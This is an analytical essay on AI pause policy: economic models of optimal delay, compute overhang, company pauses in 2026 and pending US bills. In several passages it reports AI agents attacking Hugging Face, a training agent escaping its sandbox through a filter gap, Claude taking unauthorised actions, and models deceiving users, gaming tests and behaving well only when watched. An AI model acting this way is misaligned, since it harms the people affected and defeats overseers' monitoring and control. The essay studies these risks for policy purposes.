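A developer sees its own test results first. It will usually want to go further than society would, because it keeps much of the gain and bears only part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, add that the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. They look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across everything the developer might learn.

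One paper finds that a fixed fee and a hard limit on how far development may go are enough to regulate a developer that is keener to continue than society is. Below the limit, extra research adds nothing to the developer's tax bill. If the developer gets bad enough news, it will stop voluntarily, and society will want it to stop too. A tax on each step could make it stop when it should have continued. At the limit, it must stop however confident it is.

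The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster might make a developer slightly more confident, and always just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief might want to stop. Society's loss in such a case could be arbitrarily large under an ordinary tax on research.

Formally, the limit is the level of development L that maximises

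$$[U(\mu_0, L) - U(\mu_0, 0)] + V(\mu_0, L)$$

where U is the developer's expected payoff, V is society's, and μ₀ is their shared starting belief that the technology is beneficial. The fee equals everything the developer expects to gain by going to the limit. The proof turns on a developer that learns nothing. Under this rule, that is the worst case for society, which then gets exactly the maximum above. No other rule could get more out of a developer that learns nothing, so no other rule has a better worst case.

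A fixed limit would eventually hold up a technology that had proved safe, so *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) lets the limit move. In this model, people learn both by building more and by waiting, and nobody can undo what a company has built. At each date the regulator caps the level of the technology, charging nothing below the cap and forbidding everything above it. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. It rises faster after reassuring evidence and can stop rising after bad evidence.

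Again, no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. That matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in can change its behaviour to make that happen.

The proofs settle the form of the limit but not how fast it should rise. To set the rate, a regulator must estimate the benefits and harms at every level of the technology, and those estimates are disputed. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo thought that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature with hindsight, because more powerful models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They added that perhaps no policy was warranted yet. The Hugging Face breach came a month later. An adaptive limit could have tightened in response, whereas a six-month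 pause from 2023 would have ended almost three years earlier.

### Wealth against extinction

Extinction is harder to fit into these models because in them people survive to bear the damage. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman report that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and Bostrom reports the same in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

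An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that people value an ordinary year of life at five times what they spend in a year, and that AI would multiply their spending by ten. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction (a relative risk aversion of 1), they should accept a risk of death of up to 32 percent. If their relative risk aversion is 2, the limit is 15 percent, and even unlimited wealth would raise it only to 17 percent. Satisfaction has a ceiling in the second case, so no amount of growth can make up for a high chance of extinction.

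A longer life is a different kind of benefit because AI might provide more of what death takes away. Jones found that the planner would accept a much higher total risk if AI also reduced mortality.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. The patient may die during the surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

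The basic calculation is short. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it lengthens the average life if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

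This compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. If people can wait, they must ask whether another year of safety research would save more life than ordinary deaths would take in that year. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, an improvement of one part in 40. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting gains about as much as it loses, and people should go ahead once the risk falls to roughly 20 percent.

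That death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over time, but young people rarely die, so the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about one person in 130 each year. At the actual rate, people in this example should wait until the risk falls to about 7 percent, so the model overstates the harm of a short delay.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk little. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year makes the best delay longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes it shorter, because people who are old or ill have less to lose and less time to wait.

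Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest between the building of human-level AI and its wide deployment, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about a year, and then a long slowdown. Under these assumptions, it is often best to reach human-level AI quickly, sometimes sooner than companies would by default, and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can run safety tests, the pause should be shorter when the system keeps passing and longer when it keeps failing.

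A law based on this reasoning would leave most research alone and delay the deployment of the most powerful systems. Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular law, and warns that a pause could come too early, push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. But if Barnett is right that governments may lose the power to stop AI development, they could lose it before Bostrom wants them to use it. A model can also do damage before its release, as happened in July.

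### Who counts, and who decides

The calculation counts only people now alive. This is a large restriction, because future generations would lose everything through extinction but very little through a ten-year delay.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views about AI, says he was shocked by Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's earlier work had given enormous weight to people who might live in the far future. Häggström accepts that the paper is open about leaving them out, but thinks this lets Bostrom argue for haste while denying responsibility for the recommendation. He also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. The paper doesn't mention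 consent, which a surgeon would need before operating, and Häggström thinks developers should have it from a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

Bostrom has answered similar objections from other readers. He said he would not argue that counting only living people is the correct moral view, but that it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" of several views. He also argued that voters and governments care far more about living citizens than about people in future millennia, so this view is closer to how societies make decisions than one that counts everyone equally. He pointed out that concern for children favours delay, but concern for ageing parents favours speed.

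These are good reasons for doing the calculation, but not for using 97 percent as a guide to policy. Most people care at least a little about what happens after they die, and even a little concern changes the answer a lot. If the risk starts at 50 percent in the earlier example with Bostrom's death rate, people who cared only about their own lifespans would wait about nine years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they would wait about 19. Bostrom's answers also don't address the point about consent.

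### Risk per month and risk per step

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist at Texas A&M University and not the Gans of the earlier model, separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the risk from each month in which a model of a given ability is running. Step hazard is the risk from each advance to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both:

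$$r = [h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F]\,e^{-S}$$

Here r is the risk per month, F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is the rate at which that capability improves. The function h gives the state hazard, k gives the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

Suppose a company plans five more models. Each new model adds 4 points of risk, and each month of running the models adds 1 point. If the company takes 20 months instead of 10, the new models still add 20 points, but the months add 20 instead of 10. The delay raises the total risk from 30 points to 40, unless researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

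If safety research achieves nothing in Gan's main scenario, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research also raise the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 percentage points. A waiting period before companies may use new models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then spends less time at the dangerous levels. That benefit disappears if moving faster makes each step much riskier, which is what people fear from an overhang, the sudden jump that stockpiled compute could allow.

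A regulator might want to promise that the risk will stay below a monthly ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Gan works out when the regulator can keep both promises. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

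Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole job would take at least 17.2. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule could keep both promises. In general, the time T that development takes must satisfy

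$$T \ge \frac{\ln[h(1)/c]}{a\,m}$$

where h(1) is the final model's state hazard, c is the ceiling, m is the fastest possible monthly growth of safety knowledge in the scenario, and a is the true productivity of research as a fraction of the assumed one.

Companies also need compute for development, so research must be somewhat more productive than this minimum. In Gan's solution, a company puts all its compute into safety research for a year and builds nothing stronger. Compute doubles every six months, so by then the company has four times as much. It can follow its original development schedule a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and give the rest to safety. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither offer a policy nor rule one out.

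At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have had over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, but the services grow so quickly that the first two years account for only about a fourteenth of the five-year value. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough to reach the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value.

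These figures rest on forecasters' judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent, as an illustrative figure, along with the 18 months and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan took the group's example of regulation that cuts the risk to about 40 percent, treated it as a 12-month pause, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that cut. A month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later risk. This is the most important number in the model, and because it was derived from a guess that delay would work, it can't be evidence that delay does work.

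Gan also cites lower estimates of the danger, including a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 from the group Samotsvety Forecasting and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. Lower estimates don't change the required productivity in the model, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, researchers would have to halve the final model's state hazard about once instead of almost six times. The ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to, since a company could obey it every month for 30 months while the total risk from all three companies reached 77 percent.

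In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, whereas Bostrom advises pausing late. A later start is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity triples and half of that knowledge is lost, the best time to start is the tenth month, but the risk is then 27 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent for a pause at the beginning. Gan's model starts only when AI can do all of software engineering, so its early pause is closer to Bostrom's late one than it looks. Neither model supports stopping ordinary AI research long before that point.

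If a law fixes the length of a pause or the division of compute, the dates are known but the risk depends on how well safety research goes, whereas if it sets a ceiling on risk, the length of the delay depends on that research. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In the main scenario the ceiling causes a year's delay, but the delay would be 25 months if the research were half as productive and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

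The table sets out the assumptions that matter most to the case for delay.

| Assumption | Favours delay | Favours going ahead | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people discover harm | Through time or laboratory tests | Only through wide use | Gans |
| Whether society can withdraw AI | It can't, and it would otherwise adopt AI fully | It can | Gans |
| Size of the damage | Permanent, and grows with capability | Smaller than the benefits, or preventable | Acemoglu and Lensman |
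| Value of extra income | Fades quickly as people get richer | Keeps rising | Jones |
| Whose lives count | Future generations too | Only people now alive | Bostrom |
| Pace of safety research | Steady but fairly slow | So fast that the risk soon falls, or close to zero | Bostrom |
| What extra months bring | Safety knowledge that still works on stronger models | Only more time exposed to dangerous models | Gan |

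## Would the time gained make AI safer?

A delay alone does not make AI safer, and in Gan's model an unused delay could raise the risk. So people who propose a delay have to say what researchers would do with the time and whether the results would still hold for stronger models.

### What today's models can teach

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares working on those dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do all of these things, so researchers can observe them and test remedies. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei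 explains why we must slow the pace*, he wants the effort to go into operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

The July breach supports part of this argument. Investigators could work out from the agents' messages why they attacked Hugging Face, and no model from 2023 could have provided similar evidence. But the 2023 letter also asked for shared safety protocols, and companies could have worked on those, and on monitoring, without a very capable model to study. Three years later, OpenAI's monitoring still had large gaps. Before the breach, it didn't cover every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Amodei's comparison explains why alignment researchers had little to study in 2023, but it doesn't show that a pause would have been wasted.

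If the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about those of 2026, today's models may also be too primitive to teach them much about superintelligence, which would make a pause now less useful. A stronger model may find loopholes that a weaker one couldn't. It may also recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts.

Recent evidence on this is mixed, and it covers only small steps from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which had new safety training, resisted attempts to talk it out of its safeguards significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so better methods worked on a stronger model. But a few weeks later, its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of the company's standards. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the new model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of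 unauthorised actions, according to *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Anthropic doesn't assume that its monitoring will carry over either, and before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method would leave models safe and possible to monitor, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Some safety work depends less than other work on the particular model. A company that keeps its weights on heavily restricted machines, or can stop a training run within minutes, will benefit from these measures whichever model it trains next, although a stronger model will be better at finding ways around them. Alignment training and interpretability findings are more likely to go out of date.

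Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's position depends on AI's risks being manageable with operational excellence and moderate caution. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei hasn't explained why they would continue to do so. If they do, a year of careful engineering would help a great deal. If controlling a superintelligence requires a scientific discovery that nobody has made, a year might not be enough, and no legislature can know in advance how long the discovery would take.

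### The compute that would pile up

Critics of a pause also raise the overhang objection, which is that AI capabilities could jump when the pause ends. Suppose a law stops the training of frontier models for a year and leaves the rest of the industry alone. Factories keep making chips, and companies keep installing them because customers still want the existing models. Researchers keep improving their methods, partly by experimenting on models too small for the law to cover. When the year is over, each company has far more compute than it had for its last big run, and methods it hasn't tried at full scale. Its next model may therefore be much stronger than the last, and staff will have had no intermediate models in which to notice new problems while they were still small.

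The current boom began in a similar way. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already digital. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the speed of AI progress since then to this untapped potential.

The research group Epoch AI has the figures for a rough estimate of what a year's pause would leave behind. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite its count of about 20 million AI chips in data centres, a number that Epoch expects to double roughly every nine months. Over twelve months that means growth of

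$$2^{12/9} \approx 2.5$$

or from 20 million chips to 50 million. Another Epoch estimate, which a Russian article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), summarises, gives almost the same answer. The peak computing speed of all the AI chips ever sold rose 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times, mainly because of Nvidia's newest chips. If companies used agents as researchers, they could put several times as many to work when the pause ended. Epoch expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales grew at that rate for another year, total agent capacity would rise about 3.6 times.

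So a pause that began now might end with 2.5 times as much raw compute and at least three times the capacity for agents. Better methods would add to this. If they halved the compute needed for a given result, 2.5 times the compute would achieve as much as five times the compute would with today's methods.

A pause might also discourage companies from buying chips, but probably not by much. Inference accounts for about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, according to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, and demand for it would continue. Capital expenditure at five large technology companies was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Many data centres already under construction would open during the pause.

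The table shows the size of the largest training run as a multiple of the last run before the pause, assuming that runs grow in step with the supply of chips.

| Time | No pause | A year's pause, then no limit | A year's pause, then a legal limit at the old growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just before the pause ends | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it ends | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A year later | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

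If no limit follows the pause, developers make up the whole year in one step. Their models end up no larger than they would have been anyway, so an overhang makes a pause worse than no pause only if the jump itself is dangerous. The jump could be bigger than 2.5. Heffernan cites an Epoch estimate that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips. But catching up would take longer than the table implies, because large training runs take months and developers learn from each model how to build the next.

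A government could stop chips from piling up by capping production at the few factories that make advanced AI chips. But since most AI compute goes to inference, much of the burden would fall on ordinary customers. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* names TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung among the main suppliers. These companies are Taiwanese and South Korean, so the US Congress couldn't impose a cap alone. A cap also wouldn't stop methods from improving.

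A gradual restart, as in the last column, keeps the intermediate steps. OpenAI did this on a small scale in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and trained smaller ones first to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. But the legal limit has to outlast the pause, because companies can use the accumulated chips at once if the government lifts it. A lasting limit is close to the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

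Companies could also spend the extra compute on safety. If their compute grows to 2.5 times the original amount and they use no more than that original amount to make models more capable, at least 60 percent is left for safety work and customers. Monitoring could use some of that, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Chips can't replace good research ideas, though, and a company could switch them back to training as soon as the rule expired.

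### What companies have done with their own delays

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed work several times between July and November 2026, which gives some evidence of what developers do with extra time. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then approved each job separately. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and many jobs that involved Astra stayed on hold for longer. Engineers used the time to isolate test machines more strictly and attack their own defences. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which strong models use tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless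 they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, initially to a limited group of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That week OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

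On 20 September, soon after the new defences were in place, an agent in training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot outside the company. It was supposed to be searching for information, and the training rewards already penalised such escapes. OpenAI's alarm went off within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In July the alarms had gone off three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The August work had apparently made detection much faster, but an agent could still get out of the test environment.

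OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. It abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said the September halt had hurt its competitive position. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic had incidents of its own, and over the summer it suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks. It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where models work. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic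 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced two new delays. One would postpone pretraining, the initial stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports that the company wanted the time to protect its weights and improve alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said he would extend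 the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

The other delay is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can examine the model during those two weeks, before it helps build its successor. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's example was nine months.

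Outsiders can check very little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. The newsletter still argues that something was delayed, because Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

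Independent investigators examined the July breach at OpenAI, and METR has studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. Both companies have promised outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators haven't received all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. The public can see when a company releases a model late, and investors can hold it to its filings. Outsiders have much less evidence of whether a company has paused training. Anthropic said in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026).

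A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Separating safety research from the rest

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A useful pause would restrain capabilities while safety progress and risk evaluation continued. Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to do this by exempting alignment, security and safety work.

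Some safety work, such as securing a model's weights, clearly doesn't make the model smarter. Alignment training is harder to classify, because making a model do what people want also makes it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as safety research, and Amodei was among those who developed it. It later helped to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's current work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, also makes models both safer and more useful, because a model that can't get a high score by cheating has to learn to do the task.

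In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki says the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for protection against other AI. Pachocki adds that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. But if a law exempted defensive research for this reason, a company could present almost any frontier training run as defensive.

Safety research can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach began in a safety test, and both companies later suspended some of their own tests. A pause that exempted all safety work would have allowed those tests to continue.

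Companies can separate their safety research from their other work to some extent. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure machines in August, it moved safety and alignment jobs first. But it had little reason to mislabel jobs, since the others would only be moved later. Under a legal pause, a company that called its capability research "safety" would gain months on its rivals. Tech Trenches makes a similar objection to the 14-day rule, since Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt.

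A regulator could avoid judging motives by allowing any research on existing models and forbidding the training of stronger ones. Researchers could still study current models, which Amodei calls an almost endless gold mine of insight, and test new monitors and alignment methods on them. They could not run experiments that need a stronger model, including tests of whether their methods still work on it.

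## What would the current bills and laws forbid?

The strictest bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would require companies to stop training new frontier models and stop changing many of those they already have, which would rule out some research on existing models. The other federal bills are milder and would intervene at the data centre, at release or only in an emergency. Existing state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but none lets an official halt an experiment.

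### A pause without a date

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. It would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and write the rules that end the pause.

The pause would begin at once and cover any system whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The head of the department would adjust that threshold every year. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system (adapt a finished model with extra training), or deploy one they had not yet released. Models already on sale could apparently stay on sale. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

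A bar on fine-tuning would severely restrict safety work, including some of the research that makes a pause worthwhile. A company that found a dangerous behavior in a released model could add filters or withdraw the model, but couldn't retrain it. Alignment researchers could still observe and probe large models. But alignment methods usually modify a model, so researchers could test new ones only on models below the threshold.

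The pause has no fixed end date. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That gives even a president who dislikes the department a reason to build it. But few government departments ever fill every post, and the Senate could prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm the senior officials. The pause would then work much like a ban on new frontier models.

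A company would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would write the detailed rules with advice from a scientific board, so nobody can yet tell how much research could resume.

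### Superintelligence and its precursors

The permanent ban covers AI that outperforms people in most domains and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline from before the filing, would have extended the ban to systems that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions. The consequences for a model with one of these traits are less clear. Casar told reporters that the bill bans such models, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. This difference matters because today's models already deceive their users at times. If the bill prohibits these traits outright, the department might have to take existing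 models off the market, including ChatGPT. If the traits are warning signs, the department could monitor the models and have the traits removed. The second reading fits better with the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which assigns the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

What counts as "AI building AI", which Casar says the bill forbids, is similarly unclear. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a press release in which Casar refers to AI developing new AI "instead of humans". On that reading, Claude could still write most of Anthropic's code as long as people directed the work. But The Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and a good coding model could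 plainly help with that.

Under Sanders's bill, a person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Sanders said the penalties are modeled on the laws against developing nuclear weapons.

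Prison deals with one of the problems Shavell identified, since a manager can serve a sentence even if the company could never pay for the harm. Recklessness is also easier to prove than intent. Because nobody knows before a training run exactly what the model will be able to do, managers who feared prison would probably stay well below the legal limit.

The department would work with the State Department toward international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause wouldn't wait for them.

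### A freeze on data centres

Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre from the day it became law. Its findings quote the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

Companies could keep training models in existing data centres. But they probably couldn't install newer chips, because that would count as an upgrade, so the compute in American data centres would stay roughly constant. The moratorium would therefore address the overhang better than a pause on training alone, since chips couldn't accumulate in the United States while it lasted, though algorithms would continue to improve.

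The definition is broader than the title suggests. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", but sets no numerical threshold for that term. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very high-power server racks, whatever the site is used for. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting could qualify.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that the government approved AI products before release and that workers shared in the gains. The laws would also have to stop future data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let local communities reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. Most of these conditions have nothing to do with dangerous research, so the moratorium could continue long after researchers had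 solved the safety problem. However, one Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The bill has no fines or prison terms. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each site's water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the models that companies train there, which an AI regulator would most want to know.

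The commerce secretary would also have to ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The United States itself wouldn't have passed those laws yet, so the ban would probably cover almost every country from the first day.

### Emergency powers and compulsory tests

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also require independent audits of AI companies. Trahan and Obernolte had been working on audits before the July breach. In June they circulated a discussion draft of a wider bill that provided for "independent verification organizations", according to a summary from Trahan's office. The draft would also have written the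 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, into law.

An emergency power works only if officials recognise the emergency. During the July breach, the commerce secretary would probably have lacked both the information and the grounds to act. Audits could supply some of the information, but they wouldn't help with the dangers that Barnett expects governments to recognise too late.

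Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same month. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The bill wouldn't stop any research, but it might force companies to find out how quickly they could stop their own agents. A developer can switch off the copies on its own machines but not those that other people run from published or stolen weights, so a kill switch would be least effective against the releases that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse.

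Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also from opposite parties, proposed compulsory testing in S. 2938. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests these models for dangerous behaviour, and developers would have to take part and hand over details of the training and design. The clauses on congress.wiki forbid anyone from deploying such a model without meeting these duties, and set a fine of at least $1 million a day.

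The prohibition applies only to developers that don't take part, so one that did could apparently still release a model that had done badly. The bill also wouldn't stop anyone from training such a model. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions, so it is closer to the preparation that Winter and Bullock want than to a restriction. Refusing to comply for a year would cost a developer at least $365 million, enough to ruin a small developer but not one of the largest. Sen. Blackburn's office has included a programme of the same name in a much broader proposal.

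### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his description of them as an "early outline", and they lack the legal definitions that a bill would need. They would still restrict more research than most of the bills would.

Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators with an employee's access would also work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could also block the training or deployment of models above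 certain capability thresholds if their safeguards didn't match their capabilities.

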